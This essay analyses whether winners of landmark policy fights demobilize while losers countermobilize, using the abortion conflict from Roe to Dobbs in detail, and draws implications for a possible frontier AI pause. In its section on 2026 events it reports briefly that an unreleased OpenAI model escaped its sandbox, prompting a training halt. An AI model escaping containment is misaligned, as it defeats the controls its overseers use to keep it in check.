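# Winner demobilization and loser countermobilization after landmark policy victories, and what they imply for a frontier AI pause

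## The pattern and how to tell whether it has occurred

In January 1973 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protects a right to abortion, which made most state bans unenforceable. In June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Court overturned *Roe* and left the question to legislatures. A common account of the intervening 49 years is that the abortion-rights side relaxed once it had won, while the anti-abortion side organized, gained allies in office and weakened the ruling until a more sympathetic Court ended it.

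People tell much the same story about other landmark wins, meaning laws, rulings or orders that settle a contested question in one side's favor and change the legal default. The winners, the organized side whose position the win adopted, give less money and attention. The losers give more, and in time the win weakens or falls. If politics usually goes this way, then anyone who hopes for a lasting halt to the development of the most advanced AI has a problem that begins on the day the halt takes effect. Whether it does go this way is harder to establish than the Roe story suggests, because the story bundles together four claims:

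1. After the win, the winners reduce their effort (demobilization).
2. After the win, the losers increase theirs (countermobilization).
3. The win itself causes the losers' increase.
4. The new balance between the sides produces erosion, in which exceptions, funding limits or lax enforcement weaken a win that stays formally in force, or reversal, its formal end.

Any of these can be false while others are true. If the winners' organizations double their budgets over a decade while the losers' budgets grow tenfold, the winners have lost ground without relaxing, and advice to stay vigilant would not address the problem. The losers may also organize hard and still fail. Opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, fought for a decade to overturn it and did not succeed. And if the losers' movement was already growing before the win, it might have kept growing anyway,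 in which case the growth is real but the win did little to cause it.

### What to count, and against what

Effort on either side can be measured by membership, annual revenue and volunteer hours. It can also be measured, less precisely, by attention, such as how many staff a general-purpose organization assigns to the issue or how many voters tell pollsters that the issue decides their vote. The figures have to cover a whole side because when one well-known group shrinks, its members may have moved to a newer one. A researcher who tracks only the old group would then record a demobilization that never took place. Revenue also needs correcting for inflation. US consumer prices rose more than sixfold between 1973 and 2022, so a group whose income tripled over those years lost purchasing power.

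Even accurate totals are hard to interpret without the trend before the win. Suppose a group on the losing side has 10,000 members on the day of the ruling and has been growing by 20 percent a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will have 14,400 members two years later. Someone comparing only the before and after totals could wrongly attribute this 44 percent rise to the ruling. Only membership above 14,400 would suggest that the ruling galvanized people.

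The fair way to judge whether the winning side has demobilized is to compare its income after the win with its income over several years before it. The usual mistake is to compare only with the last year of the campaign, when groups raise unusually large sums. A group that normally raises $1 million a year might raise $3 million in the year of the decisive vote and $1.5 million the year after. Its income would have halved since the campaign year, which looks like demobilization, but it would still be 50% above its normal level.

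Showing that a win caused a change in mobilization also requires a comparison with places or groups that the win affected less. *Roe* changed the law a great deal in some states and much less in those that had already legalized abortion. If the ruling drove people into the anti-abortion movement by changing the law around them, the movement's growth should have sped up more in the states where the law changed most. This test is imperfect because a national ruling can anger people even in states where the law hardly changed. Losers also often begin organizing when they see a defeat coming, so some of the growth before a win may be a response to the prospect of it. A rising trend before the win therefore weakens the claim that the win caused the growth but doesn't rule it out.

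The obvious records of the outcome are bills, votes and court cases, but it is easy to count the same thing as both effort and result. A bill shows the losers' effort when legislators introduce it, and erosion when they pass it and the courts let it stand. Adding the two together assumes the link between effort and result that the total was supposed to test. Also, not every hostile vote comes from the losers' organizing. A party that opposes the win may take a legislature because the economy is bad, then repeal the policy as a matter of course. Attributing the repeal to the change in balance requires evidence that the losers' groups contributed by drafting the bills, bringing the cases or funding the campaigns.

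The choice of which wins to examine also matters. *Roe* is the usual example largely because it was overturned. In a sample of famous reversals, the losers will have organized every time, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often losers organize and fail, or never organize at all.

### Public backlash and organized countermobilization

Writers on this subject often use "backlash" to mean either a turn in public opinion, which shows up in polls and election returns, or a campaign by organizations, which shows up in their budgets, staffing, lawsuits and lobbying records.

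Public backlash and organized opposition can each occur without the other. In the 1970s the US government required new cars to have a seatbelt interlock, a device that stopped the engine from starting until the driver buckled up. Car buyers hated it and did not need a national membership organization to make that known. Congress ended the requirement in 1974. Conversely, a trade association can spend years getting exemptions written into a rule most voters have never heard of, weakening the rule without any backlash appearing in polls. A frontier AI pause could easily meet this second kind of resistance, with a super PAC (a US committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) working against a policy that most voters like.

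The political scientist Eric Patashnik has given the most useful definition of backlash, in two versions. In *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019), he wrote that backlash occurs when people or organizations mobilize against a policy during or after its enactment, which diminishes its supporters' power and makes the policy less likely to become entrenched and expand. A campaign that achieved nothing would not qualify. His later essay, *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, requires only that "a change (or attempted change) in the policy status quo produces widely noticed resistance." This version is better for testing the pattern because it leaves open whether the resistance worked. It covers voters, organized groups and political leaders, and Patashnik thinks most episodes mix pressure from below with direction from above. Because the resistance must be widely noticed,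 the trade association with its exemptions is countermobilizing but does not meet this definition of backlash.

To see how common backlash has been, Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned the word "backlash." The most articles appeared in 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017 (102), 2016 (98) and 2019 (67). Those five years account for nearly 30 percent of the total. In the 1960s the articles were largely about civil rights, and by the 2010s they had spread to health care, trade and immigration, among other fields. Most of the backlashes with a clear ideological direction were conservative. Patashnik concludes that the 2010s were a second period of heightened countermobilization.

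That is fair evidence that the *Times* reported resistance to policy more often, and on more subjects, in the 2010s than in most earlier decades. It is weaker evidence about countermobilization. The figures are raw counts of articles in a single newspaper, so one long fight can outweigh a dozen short ones, and the counts would rise if editors simply used the word more often. They also miss most quiet lobbying and don't measure what the winners were doing.

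The biggest gap for this report is that the 1,932 articles can't be used to estimate what share of policy changes provoke a backlash, because changes that provoked none generated no articles. Patashnik's 2023 book on backlash examines some of these changes, including the deregulation of air traffic control, the government's rescue of the savings and loan industry, and a change that let people convicted of drug felonies receive welfare. These cases show that backlash is not automatic, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

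SoRelle (2025), in *Countermobilization*, a review of that book, raises a different objection, asking whether the definition is so broad that it includes ordinary politics. Political scientists already expect people who bear concentrated costs to fight the policy that imposes them. SoRelle doubts that it helps to call it backlash when patients protest the cost of managed-care insurance, or when an interest group defends its funding. SoRelle suggests keeping the word for resistance to a loss of status, real or perceived, as when North Carolina conservatives fought protections for transgender people despite bearing no material cost themselves.

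On that narrower reading, an investor who fights an AI pause to protect a shareholding is practicing interest-group politics. An accelerationist, someone who believes faster AI development is good in itself or on balance, might come closer to backlash proper if they took the pause as an official judgment that their life's work was dangerous. The label probably matters less to whether a win survives than the effort behind it. Countermobilization, a rise in organized effort by the losers to undo or limit a win, covers both people, whatever their motives.

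### What a frontier AI pause would be

A frontier AI pause would be a binding or agreed halt on training or releasing AI models beyond a stated capability, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. It could take four forms. The leading companies could agree to one among themselves. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) points in that direction by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the idea as an agreement among labs with safeguards required before each step up. A US president could try to impose a pause by executive order. Congress could pass a statute, such as the bill Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, which would halt advanced AI development until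 a new federal department had written safety rules. Or governments could sign a treaty. As of early December 2026, nobody has adopted a pause.

Several events of 2026 resemble a policy victory for a pause but fall short of one. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI stopped again in late September and, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026), resumed on October 1. OpenAI made both decisions itself, and neither bound its rivals. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls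 and auditing and leaves the companies to police themselves. The accord does not halt any AI development, and neither does the executive order President Trump signed the same day, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".

A call to slow down is also not always a call for a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's proposal is closer to a pause. If the labs agreed on a ceiling, reached it and had to wait there until they could show adequate safeguards, that would be a pause under the definition above, even if the companies called it something else.

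What counts as a reversal depends on the policy's form. *Roe* had no end date, so its end in 2022 was plainly a reversal, but a pause may be designed to expire. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the ban on superintelligence would be permanent, while the pause would last only until the new department's rules were in place (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Opponents could therefore press for weak rules to be adopted quickly instead of trying to repeal the pause. If they succeeded, the pause would expire as planned having achieved little, and a researcher who counted only formal reversals would score it as a success.

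The other forms can be undone in different ways. A later president, acting alone, can revoke an executive order. A company agreement might lapse when one signatory resumes training, with no vote or judgment to mark the date, and a country can leave a treaty or quietly stop complying. A statute is the hardest domestic form to undo and, for now, the hardest to get. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that AI legislation would have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Without the president's signature, a statutory pause would need two-thirds of both chambers, so it would start with a much wider coalition in Congress than a court ruling requires.

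No frontier AI pause has happened yet, so we can only record a baseline for later comparison. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Many of them may not want a pause. Still, if one came into force and a similar appeal to defend it drew 300 names two years later, that would be weak evidence that the winners had demobilized. Measuring countermobilization also requires a baseline. Companies and investors who already lobby against AI rules will presumably continue under a pause, so only spending above their existing trend could count as a response to it.

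## What each side did between Roe and Dobbs

Court rulings, votes and arrests between 1973 and 2022 are much easier to trace than how much effort each side made. Most figures for membership and income come from the organizations themselves, which wanted to look large to politicians and needy to donors. The figures are still good enough to compare the two sides over time and check whether the winners relaxed and the losers organized.

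### The anti-abortion side

The National Right to Life Committee (NRLC), the largest national anti-abortion group and the one that would lead the campaign against *Roe*, began turning itself into an independent lobby before the ruling. It started in 1968 with almost no money and an office at the Catholic bishops' conference. On December 9, 1972, six weeks before *Roe*, its board voted to cut official ties with the Church. According to Harris (2019), in *Social Movement Lessons From the US Anti-Abortion Movement*, the board wanted the committee to represent its roughly 250 affiliated groups and to keep its national lead, and it worried that the link with the bishops was making it harder to raise money for lobbying.

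Several anti-abortion groups grew very fast after the ruling. Minnesota Citizens Concerned for Life grew its membership by half in four months. Michigan Citizens for Life went from 10,000 members in late 1972 to 50,000 in May 1973 and 200,000 in 1976. The NRLC's convention in June 1973 drew about 1,500 people, compared with 280 to 380 the year before, though Harris thinks the committee's reorganization may explain some of the difference. *Rallying the Right-to-Lifers* (Vander Broek, 2018) reports that 10,000 people rallied in Washington and nearly 5,000 circled the Minnesota capitol on the first anniversary of *Roe*. *Mobilizing Against Backlash* (Shames, 2005) cites a list of at least 11 major groups that anti-abortion leaders founded in the seven years after the ruling, although one entry, the bishops' "Pastoral Plan", was a plan and not a group. Historians tend to cite the groups that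 grew, so these numbers probably overstate the growth of the movement as a whole.

The movement's main goal at this stage was a constitutional amendment to reverse *Roe*. Representative Lawrence Hogan proposed one eight days after the ruling, and in December 1973 the NRLC's board made an amendment its top priority. This was the hardest route, since an amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. A Senate subcommittee rejected one version 5–2 in September 1974. In 1975 the bishops launched their own campaign for an amendment, the Pastoral Plan, which called for an anti-abortion organization in every congressional district. The movement now had national organizers both inside and outside the Church. From late 1976 to 1979 activists tried to get around Congress by persuading state legislatures to call a constitutional convention, but that failed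 too. An amendment finally reached a Senate vote in June 1983 and received 49 of the 67 votes it needed.

By then a much smaller demand had succeeded. In September 1976 Congress passed the Hyde Amendment, a spending bill provision that barred Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor people, from using federal money for most abortions. Medicaid had been paying for about 300,000 a year, roughly a quarter of all legal abortions nationwide. Harris counts four Supreme Court rulings between 1977 and 1980 that left the restriction standing. The restriction eroded the right to abortion, which stayed in force although many people could no longer afford to use it. Some states softened the effect by replacing the lost federal money. Time's *The Fanatical Abortion Fight* reported in the late 1970s that 76 percent of the poor women seeking abortions lived in 15 populous states that had done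 so.

After the 1983 defeat, anti-abortion legislators sought smaller changes. Harris cites the political scientists Scott Ainsworth and Thad Hall, who counted abortion-related proposals in Congress. Between 1973 and 1984, 70 percent of the proposals tried to settle the question outright, either by reversing *Roe* or by writing it into law. That share fell to 24 percent in 1985–1992 and 13 percent in 1993–2004. The count includes proposals from both sides, so it doesn't measure the losers' strategy alone.

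Other activists turned to direct action. Isolated extremists had attacked clinics since the 1970s, and arsons, bombings and similar incidents jumped from 2 in 1983 to 29 in 1984, the year after the amendment failed. The timing is suggestive, but there is no evidence that the amendment's failure led to the attacks, and no major anti-abortion group publicly supported them. Far more people joined blockades. Operation Rescue began in 1987 and organized its supporters to block clinic entrances and accept arrest. In 1991 it brought about 25,000 activists to Wichita, Kansas, for 46 days, during which police made 3,000 arrests and three clinics closed. First Things' *Roe's Pro-Life Legacy* counts some 600 blockades and more than 33,000 arrests from 1977 to 1993.

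In May 1994 Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which prohibited the use of force to keep people from providing or obtaining an abortion. Arrests fell from an average of 2,266 a year in the early 1990s to 217 in 1994 and an average of 8 a year after that. Picketing, which stayed legal, rose from about 1,400 incidents a year to an average of more than 8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Clinics supplied these counts, and some of the rise may reflect better reporting. Even so, many activists seem to have kept protesting by legal means.

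State legislatures offered abortion opponents more opportunities. In *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, in July 1989, the Supreme Court upheld a Missouri law restricting abortion and seemed to invite further challenges to *Roe*. The NRLC drew up a list of eight restrictions, including parental consent, that its allies could adapt to each state. The American Life League, a harder-line group, insisted on seeking a complete ban. According to CQ Researcher's *Abortion* (1990), the thinking behind the NRLC's list was that voting for a total ban could hurt politicians who opposed abortion, while voting against telling parents about a daughter's abortion could hurt those who supported abortion rights.

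*Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, in 1992, disappointed the many activists who had expected the Court to overturn *Roe*. The justices kept the core of the right to abortion but replaced *Roe*'s trimester rules with a looser test. States could now restrict abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb if they did not place an "undue burden" on the woman, which allowed measures such as a 24-hour waiting period. Between 1992 and 2000, the number of states enforcing parental-involvement laws rose from 20 to 32, and Harris cites an estimate that states enacted more than 400 anti-abortion measures within ten years.

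Another wave of new state restrictions came in 2011. The Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, counted more than 90 that year, after no more than 30 in any year from 1985 to 2010. NARAL, the main abortion-rights lobby, counted 69, against a previous high of 58 in 2005, so the size of the jump depends heavily on what one counts. Harris links it to the Republicans' new majority in the US House of Representatives, but that can't be the whole explanation, since state legislatures pass these laws. Republicans had also taken control of many legislatures in the November 2010 elections, when voters were mostly worried about the economy. The anti-abortion movement contributed by having bills ready. Americans United for Life, a legal group that had moved from education to litigation soon after *Roe*, wrote model acts and claimed that many states had used one of them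 to regulate clinics.

None of this could end *Roe* without different justices, and the movement had been slow to get reliable ones. In 1981 the American Life Lobby, the same hard-line organization under an earlier name, asked its supporters for letters and money to stop the confirmation of Sandra Day O'Connor, President Reagan's first nominee. The effort failed, and eleven years later O'Connor helped write the *Casey* opinion that preserved *Roe*. Donald Trump promised in the 2016 campaign to appoint anti-abortion justices, which he said would lead "automatically" to *Roe*'s reversal. He appointed three, the last of whom, Amy Coney Barrett, replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a supporter of abortion rights who died weeks before the 2020 election. The Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs* in June 2022.

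Harris summarizes the movement's history as a series of phases, with a change of tactics each time one failed. That is broadly right, although the phases overlapped a good deal. Americans United for Life was litigating while the NRLC lobbied for an amendment, and Hyde passed seven years before that amendment was defeated. Different organizations tried different tactics, and others copied the ones that worked. The movement also took a very long time to succeed. Harris began the 2019 study believing that it had mostly failed, which was a reasonable view 46 years after *Roe* but turned out to be wrong within three years.

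### The abortion-rights side

Leaders of the abortion-rights side have said that it relaxed after *Roe*. Karen Mulhauser, then NARAL's executive director, told *Time* in the late 1970s that many of its state groups had "folded up" after the ruling while their members went on to other causes, such as the Equal Rights Amendment and the environment. "We relaxed, and the other side began to organize," she said. Sarah Weddington, the lawyer who argued *Roe*, later recalled that "our energy and contributions sagged" because people felt the Court had decided the matter. According to *Abortion Social Movements and Mass Media*, many of the radical groups that had used direct action before 1973 faded into obscurity. Population-control organizations, which had supported legal abortion for their own reasons, also drifted away from the movement.

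Some commentators go further. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that *Roe* had demobilized potential supporters of the women's movement. *First Things*, a conservative religious magazine, argues that the abortion-rights movement "almost collapsed" after its victory and never fully recovered. It points out that public support for abortion rights grew quickly before 1973 and then levelled off. But flat public support is poor evidence of a collapse, because a movement can raise more money every year without winning more people over.

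The state groups may well have folded, but NARAL's national numbers are hard to reconcile with a collapse. NARAL began in 1969 as the National Association for the Repeal of Abortion Laws, at a Chicago conference that drew 350 people. SNAC's *National Abortion Rights Action League*, an archive guide, gives that attendance but no membership count for the years before *Roe*. Mulhauser, interviewed decades later for Veteran Feminists of America's *The VFA Pioneer History Project*, remembered about 2,000 members when she joined the staff soon after the ruling, and said membership grew every year after that. NARAL opened a lobbying office in Washington and moved its headquarters there from New York in 1975. By the time Mulhauser told Time that "we relaxed", NARAL was spending about $1 million a year and had 65,000 members, more than thirty times the number she remembered from her start.

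Federal Election Commission (1981) shows how NARAL counted its 65,000 members. In February 1980 the NRLC's lawyer complained to the commission that NARAL's political action committee was illegally asking nonmembers for money, and NARAL had to explain its membership rolls. It had treated anyone who gave money as a member unless they objected, and it kept people on for up to two years after their last payment. After a change of computer firm, it also failed to remove as many as 20,000 people whose memberships had expired, out of a donor base of 80,000 names. Its fundraising consultant wrote that national groups would lose 60 percent of their members every year if they dropped everyone who had not paid within twelve months. NARAL's committee paid a penalty of $2,850.

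Removing the expired names leaves about 60,000, and a stricter definition would leave fewer. That is still many times 2,000, but much less than the 200,000 that Michigan's anti-abortion group had claimed in that state alone in 1976. The Michigan figure may be just as unreliable, since no regulator ever made the group explain it. But if both figures are roughly right, the losing side became larger than the winning side even though the winning side was also growing.

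In *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (2024), the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg, who has studied the movement since the 1980s, agrees that mobilizing became harder after a decisive victory. But she argues that the movement survived because its opponents kept giving it things to do. Her account fits both the leaders' complaints and the membership figures. When the Hyde Amendment cut off federal funding, activists organized around poor women's access to abortion. When Operation Rescue blockaded clinics, volunteers escorted patients past the protesters. The attacks also made national organizations more professional, with formal structures suited to lobbying and lawsuits. NARAL's recruitment supports her account. It told the election commission that most members joined in response to mailings about the threat to abortion rights.

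Professional organizations could also win. In 1987 abortion-rights and civil rights groups helped persuade the Senate to reject Robert Bork, an abortion opponent whom Reagan had nominated to the Supreme Court. The seat went to Anthony Kennedy, who five years later cast one of the five votes that saved *Roe* in *Casey*. The campaign against Bork, 14 years after the supposed collapse, may have kept *Roe* in force for another three decades.

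Even so, donations and memberships at the large abortion-rights organizations had fallen before *Webster*, according to Barbara Craig and David O'Brien, two political scientists whom Shames quotes. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the abortion-rights side as having spent years on the defensive against a larger and better-organized opponent. According to CQ Researcher, supporters could see the Court turning against abortion but did not believe *Roe* was in danger until a ruling showed that it was.

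*Webster* drew a large response from abortion-rights supporters, and it began before the ruling. Time's *Can Pro-Choicers Prevail* reported in August 1989 that NARAL and the National Organization for Women (NOW), a feminist group that works on many issues, had each signed up 50,000 new members since the Court agreed to hear the case. NARAL took in $1 million in July alone, as much as it had spent in a whole year a decade earlier. Adjusted for inflation, it was somewhat more than half of that year's spending. In April, three months before the ruling, at least 400,000 people marched for abortion rights in Washington by Time's count. Crowd estimates for the day vary by a factor of two, but all far exceed the 67,000 that EBSCO gives for an anti-abortion gathering earlier that year.

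Politicians noticed, and candidates who defended abortion rights won the top races in New York, New Jersey and Virginia that fall. The House voted 219–206 to let the District of Columbia spend public money on abortions, after voting the other way for nine years. Florida's governor called a special session of the legislature to restrict abortion but could not get a bill out of committee. By January 1990 only Pennsylvania had enacted new restrictions since the ruling, and that law became the subject of *Casey*. Time's *The Shifting Politics of Abortion* remarked that anti-abortion activists who had celebrated in July "must be wondering what hit them" three months later. Polls showed no change in public opinion on abortion during this period, but people who already agreed with *Roe* had started to act on their views.

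How long the surge lasted is harder to establish because the later figures count different things. NonProfit PRO's *Fearless Fundraising* puts NARAL's mailing list at about 70,000 names in 2000 and its dues-paying membership some years later at roughly 260,000. If the 2000 figure is comparable with the earlier ones, which it may not be, NARAL had lost its 1989 gains within eleven years and was back to its size in the late 1970s. Reproductive Freedom for All, as NARAL now calls itself, says that its membership and budget tripled under Ilyse Hogue, its president until 2021, but gives no totals. Charity Choices' profile of the group, *Organizing and mobilizing the 8 in 10 Americans*, claims more than 4 million members. They can hardly all be paying dues, and the number probably includes anyone who has signed up for emails. Attendance at marches gives a rough cross-check. By Staggenborg's account,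 more than a million people joined the March for Women's Lives in Washington in 2004, which suggests that the movement could still draw large crowds 31 years after Roe.

### Raising money by losing

Both sides knew that a threat could mobilize supporters. *Casey* gave each side something, because it preserved the right to abortion but gave states new powers to restrict it. Yet, as Staggenborg observes, both sides were quick to say they had lost.

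Shames looked for the same habit in fundraising letters. She coded all 241 letters in NOW's records from 1980 to 1994 for their main topics and for how often they mentioned opponents, Congress, the president and the Supreme Court. Abortion was a significant topic in 60 percent of them. Letters about abortion contained about three more mentions of the Court than other letters did, after allowing for the other topics they covered, and they also named opponents more often. She had only samples of letters from the anti-abortion side. *Roe* appeared in 10 of 15 letters from the Ad Hoc Committee in Defense of Life and in 21 of 34 from the American Life Lobby. A five-page letter from Concerned Women for America in May 1989 named it 14 times.

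Shames had also expected mentions of court cases to rise around *Webster* and *Casey*, but found no significant relationship with date. Her test was for a steady rise or fall over the whole period, so it would have missed two short peaks.

Some of the study's most useful evidence comes from the letters' claims about donations. After Bill Clinton, who supported abortion rights, won the presidency in 1992, NOW told its supporters that donations had dropped sharply, and its president, Patricia Ireland, pleaded with them not to assume the fight was over. Beverly LaHaye of Concerned Women for America had made the same plea after Reagan's re-election. Fundraisers have reason to exaggerate a shortfall, so the letters do not establish how much giving fell, but they suggest that the anti-abortion side, which had lost in court, also relaxed when it won an election.

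The study cannot show what happened in the 1970s. Political groups did not use direct mail widely until late in that decade, and the collection starts seven years after *Roe*, so the study cannot compare letters from before the ruling with letters from just after it. The letters also record only what the organizations asked for, and without records of what supporters sent back, the study cannot show whether they had lost interest.

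### How far the winners relaxed

The abortion-rights side did partly relax for a few years after 1973, losing state groups, allies and volunteers. Nobody seems to have counted them, and without totals from before the ruling we can't tell how large the loss was. NARAL grew quickly over the same years, so the movement was building up in Washington while it shrank in the states. That shift hurt the movement, because the states were where its opponents later did much of their damage.

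From the late 1970s on, abortion-rights supporters' effort rose and fell with the threat they saw. It was low before *Webster*, high in 1989, apparently lower once Clinton was elected and high again under Trump. People usually mobilized in response to a national event, such as a Supreme Court case or nomination. State restrictions such as waiting periods and clinic regulations did not have that effect, even when there were hundreds of them. In 2013, two years after the wave of new state laws, Time's *What Choice* described a movement in crisis, whose younger activists were bypassing the established organizations. Around the time *Roe* fell, The Nation's *The Fight for Abortion After “Roe” Falls* complained that the movement had underinvested in state battles. Planned Parenthood, the largest abortion provider, had just announced a $16 million advertising campaign, which was more than many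 abortion-rights groups' entire annual budgets.

The evidence that the losers organized is stronger. They kept organizing for 49 years, though not at a constant pace. The Moral Majority, a conservative Christian lobby that had opposed abortion since 1979, disbanded in 1989, and the blockades nearly ended in 1994. But the losers had a single goal, overturning *Roe*, and until they achieved it, a failed tactic or a lost election left them with as much reason to continue as before.

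From 2017 until *Dobbs*, *Roe*'s supporters marched, donated and joined organizations in large numbers, but the Senate still confirmed three anti-abortion justices. The common story that supporters demobilized after winning *Roe* is least accurate about these years.

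## Whether Roe caused the opposition, and what Dobbs adds

The anti-abortion side grew quickly after January 1973, but it had begun organizing years earlier, so membership figures alone can't establish how much of the growth *Roe* caused. Scholars have argued over this for decades, partly because if the ruling caused the opposition, reformers in other causes should be more cautious about trying to win in court. *Dobbs* added a second case for comparison in 2022, when the anti-abortion side won.

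### The argument that Roe created its own opposition

The legal historian Michael Klarman, known for arguing that *Brown v. Board of Education* provoked a backlash among white Southerners, wrote in 1997 that on the "conventional understanding" *Roe* had "spawned a right-to-life opposition which did not previously exist." *Roe as We Know It*, a 2016 review essay by Franklin, quotes that line among many similar ones. Cass Sunstein thought the ruling had demobilized supporters of the women's movement. He also thought it "may well have created the Moral Majority" and helped defeat the Equal Rights Amendment. In *The Hollow Hope*, the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued more broadly that courts can rarely bring about social change by themselves and that winning a lawsuit can strengthen a movement's opponents. Even Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who supported abortion rights, wrote in 1985 that the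 Court's intervention "appears to have provoked, not resolved, conflict."

The argument is most persuasive in explaining how a court ruling could have had this effect. Before 1973, state legislatures set abortion law, so an opponent of abortion in Ohio had little reason to join forces with one in Oregon, and a local group that defeated a bill could stop organizing. *Roe* immediately gave opponents across the country a shared grievance and target. The journalist Cynthia Gorney credits the ruling with turning scores of scattered local groups into an "instant alliance."

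The Court also went further than almost any legislature had. In January 1973 only four states had passed laws repealing their bans on abortion early in pregnancy. About a dozen others allowed it in limited circumstances, and most of the rest banned it except to save the woman's life. *Roe* protected the right to abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb.

Finally, the ruling ended the bargaining over abortion law. Legislators can compromise, and those in states whose bans had limited exceptions had done so. In *Doe v. Bolton*, decided the same day as *Roe*, the Court struck down much of Georgia's compromise law as well. Opponents who might have settled for such a law could now get it only through a constitutional amendment or new justices, and a national movement would need many years to achieve either. Benjamin Wittes, another journalist, argued that this left opponents with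 a sense of disenfranchisement that was more potent because nothing could remedy it.

If all this is right, the opposition should have been weak and compromise spreading before 1973, and the public and the parties should have split soon after the ruling.

### Abortion politics before the ruling

In *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (2011), Greenhouse, a journalist who had covered the Supreme Court, and Siegel, a legal scholar at Yale, found something quite different in records from the decade before Roe.

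From 1967 to 1970, twelve states adopted reform laws based on recommendations from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges. These laws let medical committees approve an abortion for reasons such as the woman's health, rape or likely birth defects. In 1970 Alaska, Hawaii, New York and Washington went further and allowed abortion early in pregnancy without restriction.

The Catholic Church fought the bills from the start. New York was considering one in February 1967 when parishioners at most of the state's 1,700 Catholic churches heard a letter from the bishops opposing it. Two months later the national bishops' conference noted that campaigns to loosen abortion laws had spread from 12 states to 31 since September, and it voted $50,000 for a year of organizing against them. The National Right to Life Committee grew out of that effort. The movement remained heavily Catholic.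 In 1972 the founder of New York's Right to Life group estimated that Catholics made up 85 percent of its members.

These opponents were soon winning. After 1970, state reform almost stopped. Bills failed in twelve states in 1971 and 1972. New York's legislature voted in 1972 to restore the state's old ban, and only Governor Nelson Rockefeller's veto prevented it. That November, Michigan voters rejected a referendum to liberalize the state's law, although polls had shown broad support for it. The political process had been moving toward reform in 1970, but the opponents had largely stopped it by the end of 1972. Ginsburg's remark that the process "was moving" on abortion in the early 1970s, which Chief Justice John Roberts quoted in his dissent from the Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, therefore describes 1970 better than the end of 1972.

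Republican strategists had also taken an interest. In September 1970 a priest in Santa Ana, California, responded to the state Democratic Party's support for legal abortion by inviting his parishioners to register as Republicans. More than 500 did so after Mass, and people at fourteen other churches brought the total to about 2,000. California Democrats concluded that the Republican state committee had organized the registrations as an experiment. In March 1971 Patrick Buchanan, an adviser to President Nixon, described abortion in a memo as "a rising issue and a gut issue with Catholics", most of whom had traditionally voted Democratic. He urged Nixon to reverse a Defense Department policy that allowed abortions in military hospitals. Nixon did so about a week later, and in May 1972 he wrote to the Archbishop of New York to support the campaign to restore New York's abortion ban.

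During the 1972 election the strategists broadened the message to appeal to social conservatives of any religion. They attacked George McGovern, Nixon's Democratic opponent, as the candidate of "Acid, Amnesty and Abortion", tying abortion to drugs and draft evasion. By then the two candidates' positions on abortion were quite similar. Nixon won most Catholic votes, although Greenhouse and Siegel acknowledge that abortion had little effect on how people voted that year.

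Public opinion does not fit the backlash account very well either. In the summer of 1972, 64 percent of Americans told Gallup that a woman and her doctor alone should decide whether she has an abortion. Among Catholics, 56 percent agreed, and Republicans were more likely to agree than Democrats (68 percent against 59). Rosenberg's own book reports surveys in which average approval of abortion rose from 41 percent in 1965 to 63 percent in 1972. Support did not fall after the ruling, and the pollster Louis Harris concluded in 1975 that *Roe* had "solidified" it.

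The parties also took years to split over abortion. According to Franklin, congressional Republicans voted for abortion rights more often than Democrats did until 1979, and Republican voters did not become more opposed than Democratic voters until about a decade after that. The Southern Baptist Convention supported legal abortion in some circumstances in 1971, restated that middle position in 1974 and did not condemn abortion categorically until 1980. Jerry Falwell began preaching about abortion only in the late 1970s and founded the Moral Majority in 1979, six years after *Roe*.

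### How much the reply settles

Greenhouse and Siegel "do not contend that conflict before Roe caused conflict after Roe." They argue only that bishops and party strategists had reasons to fight over abortion before there was a Supreme Court ruling to react to, and that those reasons did not disappear in 1973. Franklin goes further, arguing that the real backlash was against state legislatures and began before the courts were involved. Franklin also cites the historian Mary Ziegler's finding that Republican strategists began attacking *Roe* as judicial overreach years after the ruling, to unite groups that otherwise had little in common. On this view, the claim that the Court provoked the opposition by overreaching began partly as a campaign message.

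This is enough to reject the claim that *Roe* created the opposition to abortion. But *Roe* may have made an existing opposition much larger, and there are good reasons to think it did. The late split between the parties shows when politicians and voters moved, but the anti-abortion organizations began growing quickly almost immediately after the ruling. The referendum campaign may explain some of the early surge in Michigan's membership, but Republican leaders can hardly have caused it. Nixon told his aides to "keep out" of the case, and Gerald Ford avoided the subject for much of his presidency. The party's strategists returned to abortion only in the late 1970s, after the movement had built a national organization with the Church's help.

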